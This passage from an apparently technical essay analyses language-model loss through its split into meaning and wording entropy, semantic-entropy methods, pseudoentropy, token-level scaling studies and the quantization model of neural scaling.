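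The recent web documents that Ravanbakhsh and colleagues used probably mention events that happened after the models' training data ended. Training a larger model on the same old data can narrow down the plausible outcomes but can't reveal which one occurred. A curve fitted to the losses of many models is therefore likely to include the loss from facts like these in its constant term.

### Meaning and wording

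The difference between what a writer says and how the writer says it has an exact form. Let X be the preceding text, S the next sentence and M its meaning. Suppose that meaning is a function of the sentence, so that S leaves no doubt about M. The chain rule of entropy gives the joint uncertainty of S and M in two ways:

$$H(S,M \mid X) = H(S \mid X) + H(M \mid S,X) = H(M \mid X) + H(S \mid M,X)$$

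Since S leaves no doubt about M, the term H(M|S,X) is zero, and

$$H(S \mid X) = H(M \mid X) + H(S \mid M,X)$$

The first term on the right is the uncertainty about what the writer will say, and the second, the wording entropy, is the uncertainty about how the writer will phrase it.

Suppose a news report is about to name the host city of a conference, which is Vienna with probability 0.5 and Geneva or Oslo with probability 0.25 each. The meaning carries 0.5 × 1 + 0.25 × 2 + 0.25 × 2 = 1.5 bits. If the reporter could announce each city in eight equally likely ways, the wording adds log₂ 8 = 3 bits, for a total of 4.5. Knowing the city removes the 1.5 bits and leaves the other 3. Also knowing that this newspaper uses only two of the eight wordings removes 2 of those 3 bits, more than knowing the city did.

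Real sentences have far more than eight wordings. In *How Much Information Does a Human Translator Add to the Original?*, Zoph, Ghazvininejad and Knight (2015) asked how many extra bits it takes to specify a translation for someone who already has the original, which holds the meaning nearly fixed. They print eleven human translations of one short Chinese sentence, and no two are the same. If translators chose among only 20 equally likely versions, the chance of eleven different ones would be about 3%, so the wording entropy of this sentence is probably above 4 bits, unless the example is unusually varied. With a million equally likely translations, the entropy would be about 20 bits.

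In the same list, ten of the translations report at least twelve deaths, and the eleventh reports twelve. Whether the eleventh differs in meaning or only in wording depends on how finely one divides meanings. A finer division moves bits from the wording term to the meaning term without changing the total.

The reducible loss splits in the same way. With p for the true probabilities, q for the model's, and everything conditional on the context,

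$$\mathrm{KL}(p_S \,\|\, q_S) = \mathrm{KL}(p_M \,\|\, q_M) + \mathbb{E}_M\big[\mathrm{KL}(p_{S \mid M} \,\|\, q_{S \mid M})\big]$$

In the conference example, a model might give the three cities the right probabilities but spread each one evenly over sixteen wordings, when reporters use only eight of them. Its loss would be 5.5 bits. The extra bit is reducible and comes entirely from wording.

Both the meaning term and the wording term depend on the author. The meaning of a sentence is whatever its writer claims, which depends on the writer's interests and beliefs as well as on the facts. A flat-earther's beliefs, for example, affect both what the next sentence claims and how it is phrased.

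Both kinds of uncertainty can also affect the same token. The report might begin "Vienna will host", which names the city in the first word, or "The conference will take place in", which leaves the city until several words later. A model may be unsure of both the city and the phrasing at the start of the sentence, so the loss on the first word can reflect both.

### Estimating uncertainty about meaning

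Nobody can list every sentence with a given meaning, so researchers estimate the first term from samples. In *Semantic Uncertainty*, Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar (2023) introduced a way to do this for question answering and called the result semantic entropy. They sample several answers from the model, usually ten. A smaller language model then checks pairs of answers and puts two in the same cluster if each entails the other in the context of the question. They add up the probabilities of the answers in each cluster and compute the entropy over clusters.

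In their example, a model asked for the capital of France gives "Paris" a probability of 0.5, "It's Paris" 0.4 and "London" 0.1. The entropy over the three strings is 0.94 nats. Merging the two Paris answers gives probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 and lowers the entropy to 0.33 nats. The difference of about 0.6 nats is wording entropy.

If uncertainty about meaning reflects missing knowledge, it should be higher when the model is wrong. Kuhn and colleagues tested this with OPT, a family of open models, on trivia questions. For the largest model, the ten samples contained 3.9 distinct meanings on average when its answer was wrong and 1.9 when it was right. When one wrong and one right answer were chosen at random, the wrong one had higher semantic entropy 83% of the time.

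*Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, 2024) repeated the comparison with six newer models on five sets of questions. By the same measure, semantic entropy scored 79% on average, and ordinary entropy, which also counts differences in wording, scored 69%. Much of a model's uncertainty in sentence-length answers therefore has little to do with whether the answer is correct.

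One limit of using semantic entropy to analyze the loss is that it measures the model's uncertainty without showing where it comes from. It is high when someone asks for a good name for a cat, even though the model isn't missing any facts, and low when the model has learned a common misconception and repeats it every time.

The scale of these estimates is another problem. Kuhn and colleagues got their best results by sampling at a temperature of 0.5, which favours likely answers more than the model's own probabilities do. Farquhar and colleagues excluded the least likely tokens and averaged the log-probabilities over the length of each answer. These choices are reasonable for ranking answers by how doubtful they are, but the resulting numbers don't measure how many bits uncertainty about meaning adds to the loss.

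Finally, the clusters depend on correctly judging which answers mean the same thing. Kuhn and colleagues labelled 300 answers by hand and found that the automatic judgement was right 93% of the time on trivia and 96% on questions about a given passage. In a typical failure, the question was when a broadcaster launched its digital service, and some sampled answers gave 1998 while others gave 1 October 1998. The full date entails the year but not vice versa, so the method put the answers in separate clusters and treated a consistent model as uncertain.

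Ahdritz and colleagues tried to distinguish more directly between uncertainty from a missing fact and uncertainty from an open choice, where several next tokens are reasonable. They added a possible next token to a prompt, repeated the prompt after it, and checked whether the model then repeated the token. They hypothesized that a model would copy the token as new information if it lacked a fact, and would be less likely to copy it if the choice was open. The test predicted better than chance where a much larger model would be confident. However, they used the larger model's confidence in place of the truth, so any fact that the larger model also lacked counted as an open choice.

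### From short answers to running text

Semantic entropy suits a sentence that makes one claim in answer to one question. It is harder to apply to longer text, as Farquhar and colleagues found with short biographies written by GPT-4. Regenerating each sentence several times and clustering the results can give high entropy even when the model has little uncertainty about any of the facts, because one version may describe the person's family and another their profession.

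To detect false claims in biographies, researchers had a language model break each biography into factual claims and write questions that each claim would answer. They then measured the semantic entropy of the answers. On 150 claims about 21 people, this identified false claims better than asking the model whether each claim was true. The method works because it discards the uncertainty about which fact comes next. But that uncertainty is part of H(M|X) for someone predicting the biography, and possibly a large part.

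Later methods for long text make similar trade-offs. *AGSC* (2026) checks each sentence of a long answer against other sampled answers. If these mostly neither support nor contradict the sentence, the method either splits it into smaller facts or skips it as irrelevant. The calculation leaves out skipped sentences, but their words would still count toward a model's prediction loss.

*Automated Creativity Evaluation of Language Models Across Open-Ended Tasks* (2026) includes the choice of content in its measurement. At each step of an open-ended task, it samples ten possible next steps from a model, clusters them by meaning and computes the entropy over the clusters. This entropy is closer to the first term of the decomposition. But ten samples form at most ten clusters, so the entropy can't exceed log₂ 10, or about 3.3 bits, even if a story could continue in thousands of ways.

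Clustering is harder when meanings overlap only partly. *Intent Factored Generation* (2025) uses a language model to judge whether two responses are similar, and puts all responses linked by a chain of similar pairs into one cluster. If "in 1998" counts as similar to both "in March 1998" and "in October 1998", all three end up in the same cluster, although the last two contradict each other. *Semantic Uncertainty Quantification Needs Factual Equivalence* (2026) describes another approach, which computes an entropy from graded similarities instead of clusters. This avoids arbitrary cut-offs, but the decomposition above no longer applies, because it requires each sentence to have exactly one meaning.

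In *Semantic Chunking and the Entropy of Natural Language*, Zhong, Sivan and colleagues (2026) start from the structure of a whole text instead. They had language models divide each of 925 Reddit stories into a few coherent chunks, then divide those chunks again, and so on, down to single tokens or small groups of tokens. The chunk sizes resembled those of trees that split at random into at most four parts at each level. The entropy of such random trees is about 2.5 nats per token, close to Llama 3.3 70B's average loss of 2.56 on the stories. The two quantities also rose and fell together across types of text, and both were lower for children's stories than for poetry.

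Zhong and colleagues suggest that the organisation of meaning contributes substantially to the entropy of language. It can't account for nearly all of the loss, although the two numbers, taken literally, imply that it does. A tree records only the lengths of the chunks, not their contents. If a text determines its tree, then by the chain rule a tree entropy of 2.5 would leave at most 0.06 nats per token for choosing the words. The trees of real stories must therefore be considerably more predictable than random trees, even though their chunk sizes look similar. None of these methods measures what share of a model's loss on ordinary text comes from wording.

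### Text that is costly to predict

Majumdar counts arithmetic and formal proofs as tasks without uncertainty, because the problem determines which answers are correct. This is true in terms of entropy, but a model also has to find the answer. Yudkowsky gives the extreme example of a web page that lists hashes followed by the texts that produced them. A hash function turns any text into a string of fixed length. A good one is easy to compute, but nobody knows a practical way to recover the text from the string.

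Suppose each entry in a dataset contains a random password with 100 bits of entropy and its 256-bit hash. The password determines the hash, so each entry contains only 100 bits of information. If the password comes first, a predictor that can compute the hash function has a loss of 100 bits on the password and none on the hash. If the hash comes first, a predictor with unlimited computing power still has a total loss of 100 bits, because it can work out the password from the hash. Any practical predictor has a loss of 256 bits on the hash, which it can't distinguish from random bits, and another 100 on the password. Putting the hash first therefore leaves the entropy the same but raises the lowest practical loss from 100 bits to 356.

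Anyone with a computer can write a list of hashes, but no person could predict it. Yudkowsky concludes that predicting text can require more skill than its writers have. Commenters replied that this is little help in predicting what a particular model will learn. A model has limited capacity, and guessing hashes slightly better would barely reduce its loss, so training leads it to give every possible character the same probability and use its capacity elsewhere.

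Cryptographers measure this apparent randomness with pseudoentropy. A source of text has a pseudoentropy of at least k bits if there is another source with k bits of real entropy and no efficient algorithm can tell the two apart. *Limitations on Autoregressive Token Generation via Sequential Sampling* (2026) defines the pseudoentropy of one variable given another, and the gap between this conditional pseudoentropy and ordinary conditional entropy. In the list with the hashes first, the gap is 256 bits per entry.

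*Universal Hardness From Masking Channels* (2026) describes earlier results showing that the lowest loss that circuits of limited size can reach is approximately the pseudoentropy. This is the highest entropy of any distribution that similar circuits can't distinguish from the true one. A predictor with limited computing power can't tell the gap between the pseudoentropy and the true entropy from real noise.

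In *Language Modeling is Monotone Compression*, Mazor, Morgan and Pass (2026) assume that one-way functions (functions that are easy to compute but hard to invert) exist, as most cryptographers believe. Under this assumption, they prove that an efficient program can compress some sources of text to their entropy, while every efficient next-token predictor has an excess loss on those sources that grows at least in proportion to the length of the text.

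A good predictor always yields a good compressor, but the reverse isn't always true. Consider a list in which each entry is a hash followed by the password it was computed from. A compression program reads the whole entry before it writes anything, so it can store only the password and let the decompression program recompute the hash. A next-token predictor has to give probabilities for the hash before the password appears. Mazor and colleagues prove that a good compressor does yield a good predictor if its codes sort in the same order as the original texts.

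Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, separate what an observer with limited computing time can learn from what looks random to it. Among all programs P that run within a time limit T and assign probabilities to a dataset Z, they choose the one that minimises

$$|P| + \mathbb{E}\,[\log_2 1/P(Z)]$$

where |P| is the length of the program in bits. The second part, evaluated for the chosen program, is the time-bounded entropy, the randomness that remains for this observer. The length of the chosen program is the epiplexity, the amount of structure that the observer can extract.

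The output of a secure pseudorandom generator provably has almost the maximum time-bounded entropy and almost no epiplexity. For example, a generator might expand a secret 256-bit key into a million bits. The Shannon entropy of the output is 256 bits, but an efficient observer without the key would see close to a million bits of noise and find nothing in it to learn.

Hashes and keys are rare in ordinary prose, though Finzi and colleagues mention configuration files full of them. Milder cases are common, such as the product of two long numbers, the output of a program or the last line of a derivation. How predictable these are depends on the model. Finzi and colleagues suggest that it may matter whether a language model computes for a fixed or variable number of steps. A model may be unable to predict the digits of a product in a single pass but could get them right after writing out the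 multiplication.

### Four hard cases

When a writer spells Hillary Clinton's first name "Hilary", it may be a typo or a mistaken belief about the spelling. The first misspelling adds the same loss either way. The next time the name appears, the writer will probably use two l's if it was a typo and one l if it was a mistaken belief. The error reveals something about the author only in the second case, and a model that uses this information can predict later tokens more easily. If the article is about someone else whose name really is Hilary, the spelling is an ordinary fact about that person.

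A hedge such as "probably" can belong to any of several categories. It may reflect weak evidence for a claim, which is a fact about the world, or the writer's limited knowledge of good evidence. It may also be the habit of someone who qualifies every claim, in which case most readers would call it wording. Under semantic entropy it still changes the meaning, because "The letter probably dates from 1648" does not entail "The letter dates from 1648". If the hedge appears half the time regardless of the evidence, it carries one bit, and which term of the decomposition that bit belongs to depends on how meaning is defined.

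Suppose a writer sincerely believes that the Battle of Hastings took place in 1067. Learning the correct date, 1066, makes a model worse at predicting this token. If one writer in a thousand makes the mistake and nothing in the context reveals it, the best possible predictor gives "1067" a probability of 0.001 and has a loss of about 10 bits when it appears. A model that was certain of 1066 would have a higher loss. Although the error is in the meaning of the sentence, predicting it better requires information about the writer's beliefs rather than the battle, such as an earlier sentence with the same mistake or a source that the writer copied.

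A measured value can be hard to predict for several reasons at once. Suppose a student reports the melting point of aspirin to a tenth of a degree, and such measurements vary around the textbook value with a standard deviation of half a degree. If a model can only narrow the answer to between 50 and 250 °C, with all 2,000 values equally likely, the uncertainty is 11 bits. Knowledge of the textbook value removes 6.6 bits, leaving about 4.4 from the scatter if it follows a bell curve. These remaining bits also mostly reflect facts about the world, because the scatter depends on the purity of the sample and the accuracy of the thermometer, and earlier readings from the same sample would reduce them. The uncertainty also depends on how many decimal places the student chose to report.

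## Which tokens larger models predict better

Studies that compare models token by token find that the drop in average loss from small models to larger ones is concentrated in certain tokens. Larger models gain little on words like "of" and "the", which small models already predict well, and gain most on names, other nouns and rare words in general. It is less clear what larger models have learned that produces these gains.

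### Names and rare words

Some of the most detailed comparisons of smaller and larger models come from research on how people read. People spend longer on words that are hard to predict, so psycholinguists use a language model's surprisal at each word to estimate how long readers will spend on it. Beyond a certain size, models that predict text better give worse estimates of reading time, and researchers looked at individual words to find out why.

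Oh and Schuler (2022), in *Why Does Surprisal From Larger Transformer-Based Language Models Provide a Poorer Fit*, compared 17 models from the GPT-2, GPT-Neo and OPT families, with 124 million to 66 billion parameters. They used reading times from 181 people who read ten stories word by word, and eye movements from 10 people who read 67 newspaper editorials. For each model, they fitted a regression that predicted reading times from the model's surprisal and simple features such as word length. In every family, larger models gave a worse fit.

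To find the words responsible, they then labelled each word by its part of speech, whether it belonged to a name, and its place in the sentence structure. They found the group of words on which the regression's errors grew most steeply as the models improved, set it aside and searched again. Names ranked first or second for every combination of text and model family, and other nouns and adjectives also ranked high. The regressions underestimated how long people took to read these words because the larger models predicted the words so well.

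On the noun and adjective groups, the largest model in a family typically had an average surprisal more than 2 bits lower than the smallest, so it gave the word about four times the probability. This gap was larger than the gap over the whole text. On modal verbs such as "could" and "must", the gap was less than 1 bit.

Oh and Schuler chose these groups because the regressions failed on them, so they are not a fair sample of all nouns. A follow-up, *Frequency Explains the Inverse Correlation of Large Language Models' Size* (Oh, Yue and Schuler, 2024), used a simpler criterion, dividing the words of each text into fifths by how common they are in a corpus of about 33 billion words. It also added the Pythia family of models and two more sets of reading data. Small and large models differed most on the rarest fifth. Since the fifths are the same size, the rarest fifth also accounted for the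 largest share of the total difference in loss.

Liu, Škrjanec and Demberg (2023), in *Temperature-scaling surprisal estimates improve fit to human reading times*, found that calibration generally improved with size across four sizes of GPT-2. This is evidence against the possibility that larger models give names high probabilities only because they are overconfident, which would increase their loss whenever a different name follows. Dividing the logits by about 2.5 before converting them to probabilities flattened the models' predictions and improved their fit to human reading times by 14% to 89%, mainly on words that the tokenizer splits into several tokens. But it also made a standard measure of calibration error more than ten times worse. Readers apparently find many of these multi-token words less predictable than they really are.

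The poor fit to human reading is also specific to a model's final output. In *Large Language Models Are Human-Like Internally*, Kuribayashi, Oseki and colleagues (2025) extracted next-word predictions from the inner layers of 21 models and found that those from large models match human reading as well as small models do, or better. This weakens the case that large models process language unlike humans. It doesn't affect the finding about rare words, since the loss depends only on the final output.

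### When the gains arrive

The developers of Pythia released copies of each model saved at many points in training, which Oh and colleagues used to see when predictions of rare words improve. In the first 256 training steps, models of every size mainly learned to predict common tokens. They then began to improve on rarer ones, but size made little difference until about step 1,000, after two billion tokens of training. The larger models did better from step 2,000, and by the end of training, at 300 billion tokens, the gap between large and small models was widest on the rarest words. One would expect this if a model must be trained on an item a certain number of times before learning it.

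*Transformer-Based Language Model Surprisal Predicts Human Reading Times Best* (Oh, 2023) found that most models fit human reading times best after about two billion training tokens. Learning to predict rarer words makes a model more like a human reader up to that point and less like one afterward.

Larger models could be learning different things from smaller ones, or the same things sooner. To investigate this, Xia, Artetxe and colleagues (2022), in *Training Trajectories of Language Models Across Scales*, compared six OPT models of 125 million to 175 billion parameters, all trained on the same text with the same tokenizer. They tracked the perplexity of individual tokens in held-out text across training checkpoints and looked for tokens whose perplexity was falling, rising or flat (within about 5% of its average). About 60% of tokens fitted one of these categories, and the rest fluctuated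 too much to classify.

The tokens whose loss stayed flat were mostly prepositions, determiners and punctuation. Tokens that were flat for the 1.3-billion-parameter model after a tenth of its training were also flat for the larger models, but tokens that were flat for the largest model were still improving in the smaller ones. The loss on some tokens rose during the training of the 1.3-billion-parameter model, while in larger models it rose and then fell. Xia and colleagues could not find what these tokens had in common.

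The curves for different model sizes largely overlap when the results are plotted against overall perplexity instead of training time. A large model early in training and a smaller one late in training therefore make similar predictions if their overall loss is the same. Within one model family, evidence about larger models is also evidence about longer training. This may not hold for models trained on different data, because a model trained on more code and fewer novels could reach the same average loss but be better at predicting different tokens.

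Xia and colleagues also generated text that a small model finds more likely than a large one does. At each step, they subtracted the probabilities of a 30-billion-parameter model from those of a 125-million-parameter one, discarded the negative values and chose the next token from what was left. The resulting text was grammatical but made little sense, as in "Fortunately, it wasn't all that great." Early in training, models of all sizes gave such text increasing probability, but the larger ones later gave it less. The researchers concluded that small models already handle the language well and that larger ones mainly acquire other kinds of knowledge. However, the method selects the most extreme disagreements, so it doesn't show how much of the ordinary difference in loss is of this kind.

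### Tokens that stay hard

A token can also have a high loss throughout training. In *Rho-1*, Lin, Gou and colleagues (2024) further trained a model with about a billion parameters on 15 billion tokens of mathematical web pages, and measured its loss on about 320,000 held-out tokens after every billion training tokens.

| Loss during the further training | Share of tokens |
|---|---|
| Low throughout | 51% |
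| Fell from high to low | 26% |
| Rose from low to high | 12% |
| High throughout | 11% |

Loss fell markedly on only about a quarter of the tokens and rose on nearly half as many. The average loss falls smoothly because it combines these decreases and increases.

The 11% of tokens can still account for a large part of the loss. If their average loss were 5 nats, they would add 0.55 nats per token to the overall loss while contributing nothing to its decline. Lin and colleagues suggest that these tokens are probably inherently unpredictable. That is plausible for many of them, but the evidence comes from one small model. A larger model might well learn to predict some of them, such as the result of a long calculation.

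They then tried training only on tokens that seemed worth learning. They first trained a reference model on half a billion tokens of high-quality mathematical text. For each token x in the web pages, they compared its loss with that of the model in training:

$$\text{excess loss} = L_{\text{model}}(x) - L_{\text{reference}}(x)$$

The excess is near zero if both models predict a token well or both predict it equally badly. It is large when the reference model has learned something that the model in training has not. The billion-parameter model then learned only from the 60% of tokens with the largest excess. It averaged 38.1% accuracy on nine mathematics tests, compared with 21.6% after ordinary training on the same pages. For a 7-billion-parameter model that used 70% of the tokens, accuracy rose from 55.8% to 66.2%.

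These gains fit the argument that unpredictable tokens add noise to training without any consistent direction. But the method also favours tokens that resemble the reference text, which included worked problems much like those in the tests, so some of the improvement probably comes from the change in subject matter. The reference model also started from the same base model as the one in training, so a fact missing from both the base model and the reference text would have a small excess loss, as a random number would.

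### What a larger model resolves

Ahdritz and colleagues asked which of a small model's uncertainties disappear in a larger one. They tested whether the small model's internal activity can be used to predict which tokens the larger model will be confident about. As in their test of whether a model repeats a suggested token, they used the larger model's confidence as a stand-in for the truth.

In the main experiment, they ran LLaMA models with 7 billion and 65 billion parameters on Wikipedia articles created after the models' training data ended. They kept the tokens for which the smaller model's prediction had an entropy of 2 to 3 bits, equivalent to a choice among four to eight equally likely tokens. They labelled a token knowable if the larger model's entropy was below 0.2 bits, and unknowable if it was within 0.1 bits of the smaller model's. They left out the tokens in between.

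They also balanced the two labels separately for each preceding token. Otherwise, a classifier could do well just by learning that the word after a full stop is usually hard to predict.

Finally, they trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that computes a weighted sum of the activations in one layer of the small model. The probe had no access to the larger model's output. Given a random pair of one knowable and one unknowable token, it scored the knowable token higher 93% of the time. The best rule based only on the small model's entropy did so 54% of the time, barely better than chance. The same probe scored 79% on computer code, 81% on transcripts of the European Parliament and 88% on a question-and-answer site, without training on any of them.

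The small model's activations therefore contain information about whether more knowledge would help, beyond how uncertain the model is. Some of this information may be shallow. In a similar experiment with Pythia, a probe worked even on the first layer, where a model has done little more than combine nearby words. A phrase like "was born in" strongly suggests that a specific fact comes next, even to a reader who has never heard of the person.

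The task is much harder without the artificial gap and the balancing. When tokens were labeled by whether the larger model's uncertainty was above or below 1 bit, the linear probe's score fell to 83%. In ordinary text, the larger model was about as uncertain as the small one on most of these tokens, so knowable ones were rare. A more flexible probe was right about 70% of the tokens it flagged as knowable, but it found only 14% of the knowable tokens.

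The larger model is an imperfect guide to which tokens are knowable. Some of the articles give census populations for small districts of Yemen, and a figure that neither model has learned counts as unknowable. A passage that the larger model has memorised counts as knowable even if nobody could have predicted it, which is why the researchers used new articles. The labels also depend only on the larger model's confidence, so they do not distinguish confident mistakes from confident correct predictions.

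"Knowable" also covers more than facts. Ahdritz and colleagues point out that larger models detect patterns that might look random to people, such as obscure idioms and old verb forms. They found that many of the tokens only the larger model could predict were dates, people and technical terms. But they label as knowable the token after "The" at the start of the second sentence of an article about a Northern Irish football cup. No fact about football determines that token, so the larger model is presumably confident because it has learned how Wikipedia articles about football seasons are usually written.

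By the same measure, the repetition test scored about 70% with the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA but only about 54% with Pythia, which tends to copy whatever is in its prompt.

### Ranks and probabilities

The loss can also be split by kind of error rather than by token. *What Scales in Cross-Entropy Scaling Law?* (Yan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) starts from the correct token's rank error e, which is the number of tokens to which the model gave a higher probability. If the correct token was ranked first, e is 0, and if it was ranked second, e is 1.

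Let p_e be the share of tokens with rank error e, and let Q_e be the geometric mean of the probabilities that the model gave the correct token in those cases. Grouping the tokens by rank error gives a loss of −Σ p_e log Q_e. Now let C be the sum of all the Q_e, and let q_e = Q_e/C, so that the q_e add up to one. The loss then splits exactly into three terms:

$$L = -\sum_e p_e \log p_e \;+\; \sum_e p_e \log \frac{p_e}{q_e} \;-\; \log C$$

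The first term, error-entropy, depends only on how often the correct token ranks first, second, third and so on in the model's predictions. The second, self-alignment, measures the mismatch between these frequencies and the model's probabilities. The third involves the model's confidence, log C, which is higher when the model gives correct tokens more probability at each rank.

Suppose a model ranks the correct token first 60% of the time, always giving it a probability of 0.6, and second the other 40%, always giving it a probability of 0.3. The loss is 0.788 nats. Error-entropy accounts for 0.673, self-alignment for 0.010 and the confidence term for 0.105.

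Yan and colleagues computed the terms for 32 models with 14 million to 72 billion parameters and tested how well each follows a power law in model size. The table shows the fit across all the models as R², where 1 is perfect.

| Test text | Total loss | Error-entropy | Self-alignment | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 0.84 | 0.86 | 0.36 | 0.02 |
| C4 | 0.87 | 0.90 | 0.22 | 0.05 |
| Code from GitHub | 0.67 | 0.72 | 0.32 | 0.02 |

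Only error-entropy follows a power law about as closely as the total loss does, and its fit is slightly better. This pattern is less consistent within single model families. Self-alignment also fits a power law well for the Qwen models, with an R² of 0.85 to 0.95, and on C4 the total loss fits slightly better than error-entropy for both Pythia and GPT-2.

If the pattern holds, larger models improve mainly by ranking the candidates better, and less by adjusting how much probability they give to each rank. The pattern would also make forecasts of the total loss less reliable. Error-entropy makes up nearly 90% of the loss in the smallest models and a declining share in larger ones. Yan and colleagues use this decline to explain why the loss of very large models falls more slowly than a power law predicts. However, an irreducible minimum loss would cause the same slowdown, and their fits have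 no constant term to represent one.

Error-entropy also has a minimum. It is the same quantity as Shannon's upper bound on the entropy of English, with a model in place of the human guesser. In the earlier example, where 60% of positions are certain and the rest are coin tosses, a perfect predictor has a loss of 0.4 bits per position but an error-entropy of 0.72, and no model can do better. The loss is lower because self-alignment adds 0.10 bits to the error-entropy and the confidence term subtracts 0.42.

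A pure power law for error-entropy must therefore eventually fail, and error-entropy is not the same as the reducible loss. Error-entropy also doesn't distinguish between subjects, so moving "whilst" from second place to first in the model's ranking counts exactly as much as doing the same for the correct date of a battle.

### From older models to newer ones

Most of the token-level evidence comes from models released between 2019 and 2023. The reading-time studies used GPT-2, GPT-Neo, OPT and Pythia, and the 2025 study by Kuribayashi and colleagues reused three of these families. Yan and colleagues tested newer models, including Llama 3.1 with 405 billion parameters in an additional analysis. However, they reported averages over all tokens and did not separate names or rare words. In 2026 work on disagreement between copies, Ravanbakhsh and colleagues sorted tokens by difficulty, not by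 type of word.

None of these later studies repeats the breakdown by word type or frequency on newer models, so the older results are best read as describing growth from roughly a hundred million parameters to tens of billions. The pattern may also weaken at the top of this range, since Oh and colleagues mention that surprisal differed very little among the very large models they examined. Once models predict most names well, further gains may have to come from predicting other things, such as long calculations or the habits of individual writers.

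### Are rare words facts?

A model can predict a name in several ways, so even if names improve most, larger models may not mainly be learning facts. In an article about Elvis Presley, "Presley" is easy to predict after "Elvis" because the two words so often occur together. Oh and Schuler use this example to explain why names are so much easier for models than for readers. Later in the article, a model can copy "Presley" from the first paragraph. It might predict "Memphis" because the article is about rock and roll. Only a case like "Tupelo" after "was born in" clearly requires a fact about him.

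To help separate these possibilities, Oh and colleagues measured surprisal on the rarest fifth of words again after cutting the context to the last 49, 24 or 9 tokens. Surprisal rose for all eight Pythia models, and it rose more for the larger ones. So part of the larger models' advantage comes from making better use of distant text, either by copying names from it or by working out the topic. But the larger models still predicted these words better with only nine tokens of context. Their remaining advantage could come from word association, as with "Elvis" and "Presley", or from factual knowledge, and the test doesn't distinguish between the two.

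Copying could account for much of the gain even if a larger model also knows more. Suppose a name appears ten times in an article. On the first mention, a small model has a surprisal of 20 bits and a large one 17, because the large one knows more about the subject. On each of the nine later mentions, the small model has a surprisal of 3 bits and the large one 1, because the large one is better at using the earlier mentions. The large model's total surprisal is 21 bits lower, and 18 of those bits come from the later mentions. Oh and colleagues did not analyse first and later mentions separately, so their results could fit a split like this one or the reverse.

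Xia and colleagues show that larger models can achieve lower loss without using any facts. They replaced between 20% and 100% of the tokens in ordinary text with random ones. Larger models had lower perplexity at every level of replacement, including on completely random text. The researchers attribute this to larger models adapting better to whatever pattern the context sets.

Some details of the reading data suggest that copying is not the whole explanation. In the ten stories, Oh and Schuler left the names of fictional characters out of the name category. A model can learn most such names only from the story itself, so copying probably plays a smaller part in that result. Memorisation is another possibility. One of the texts that Oh and colleagues added is a 1920 Agatha Christie novel that is freely available online, and a model trained on it could predict the names from memory, without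 any knowledge of the world.

Rarity is also a poor measure of whether predicting a word depends on knowing a fact. "Gloaming" is rarer than "dusk", but choosing it is a matter of style. Many facts are expressed in common words. Whether a drug "did" or "did not" reduce deaths in a trial may be the most important fact in an article, but these words are in the most frequent fifth, where the models differ least. A small change in the average loss on such words could reflect a large change in knowledge, because only a few of their occurrences depend on a fact.

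A model's loss on a factual sentence can fall without the model having learned the fact. Xia and colleagues measured the perplexity of right and wrong answers to 74 sets of multiple-choice questions, and both fell as the models grew. Larger models are better at predicting how an answer will be phrased, whether or not it is true. The gap between the two perplexities reflects knowledge, and it widened gradually during training as the models got better at choosing the right answer. To find out how much of the improvement on names is factual, researchers could test whether larger models favour the correct name over an equally plausible wrong one by a wider margin when a name is first mentioned in a new article.

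## Rare facts as a source of late gains

Larger models gain most on names and other rare words. This is to be expected, because a rule that helps in every sentence greatly lowers the average loss, so a model learns it early, whereas something that helps once in a million tokens barely changes the average. A strong model has already learned most of the frequent things, so what it can still learn must mostly be rare. These rare things need not be facts, however.

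### Learning in order of use

Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, turned this reasoning into a formula. They assume that what models learn comes in discrete pieces, called quanta, and that a model has either learned a piece or not. Models learn the most frequently used pieces first, and the frequencies follow a power law. The k-th piece helps with a share of tokens equal to

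$$p_k = \frac{k^{-(a+1)}}{\zeta(a+1)}$$

where a is positive and the zeta function in the denominator makes the shares add up to one. Suppose that each token depends on one piece, and that its average loss is B before the model learns that piece and A afterwards. A model that has learned the first n pieces then has a loss of

$$L_n = A + (B-A)\sum_{k=n+1}^{\infty} p_k \;\approx\; A + \frac{B-A}{a\,\zeta(a+1)}\,n^{-a}$$

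The last step replaces the sum with the integral of k^−(a+1) from n to infinity, which is n^−a/a. The excess loss above the minimum A therefore falls as n^−a. With a = 0.34, the exponent on model size in Hoffmann's formula, a model needs about eight times as many pieces to halve this excess.

If every piece takes up the same number of parameters, n is proportional to model size N, and the excess falls as N^−a. Now suppose a model must see a fixed number of examples to learn a piece. Trained on D tokens, it can learn the pieces whose frequency is above some multiple of 1/D. Their number grows as D^(1/(a+1)), so the excess falls as D^(−a/(a+1)).

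The exponent for data should thus always be smaller than the one for size. Hoffmann's published exponents are 0.34 for size and 0.28 for data, which roughly agrees with the model's prediction of 0.25 for data. But the refit by Besiroglu and colleagues reverses the order, with 0.348 for size and 0.366 for data.

The predictions hold on a toy task designed to satisfy the assumptions. A small network receives 100 random bits and a marker for one of 500 subtasks. Each subtask has its own set of three bits, and the network has to work out whether they add up to an odd or an even number. The loss on each subtask stays flat, then drops suddenly once the network is large enough or has trained long enough, usually earlier for more common subtasks. The average loss over all subtasks falls smoothly, as a power law.

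The pattern is less clear in real language models. Michaud and colleagues measured the loss of seven Pythia models on about 10 million tokens. On some tokens the loss drops abruptly at one model size, as if the prediction depended on a single piece. On most tokens it falls at several sizes, as would happen if many pieces each contributed a little. The researchers call these two cases monogenic and polygenic, terms borrowed from genetics. They had only one training run per size, so some of the abrupt drops could be chance. They also concede that a smooth process might explain the gradual curves more simply than a large number of hidden pieces.

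They then tried to find the pieces by grouping 10,000 tokens that the smallest Pythia model predicted well. Tokens went in the same group if training on them would change the model's parameters in similar ways. Many groups made sense, such as one in which the model continues a numbered sequence. If the theory is right, the group sizes should follow a power law with a slope of −(a+1). The loss of the Pythia models gave a = 0.083, so the expected slope was −1.08. The measured slope was −1.24, with an uncertainty of at least 0.2.

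This is weak support, because the measurement would fit a different exponent about equally well. The exponent 0.083 comes from a power law without a floor. Hoffmann's 0.34 comes from a formula with a floor, and would give an expected slope of −1.34. The groups also contain only tokens that a model with 19 million parameters already predicts, so they can't show what a large model learns late.

### Facts, skills or habits

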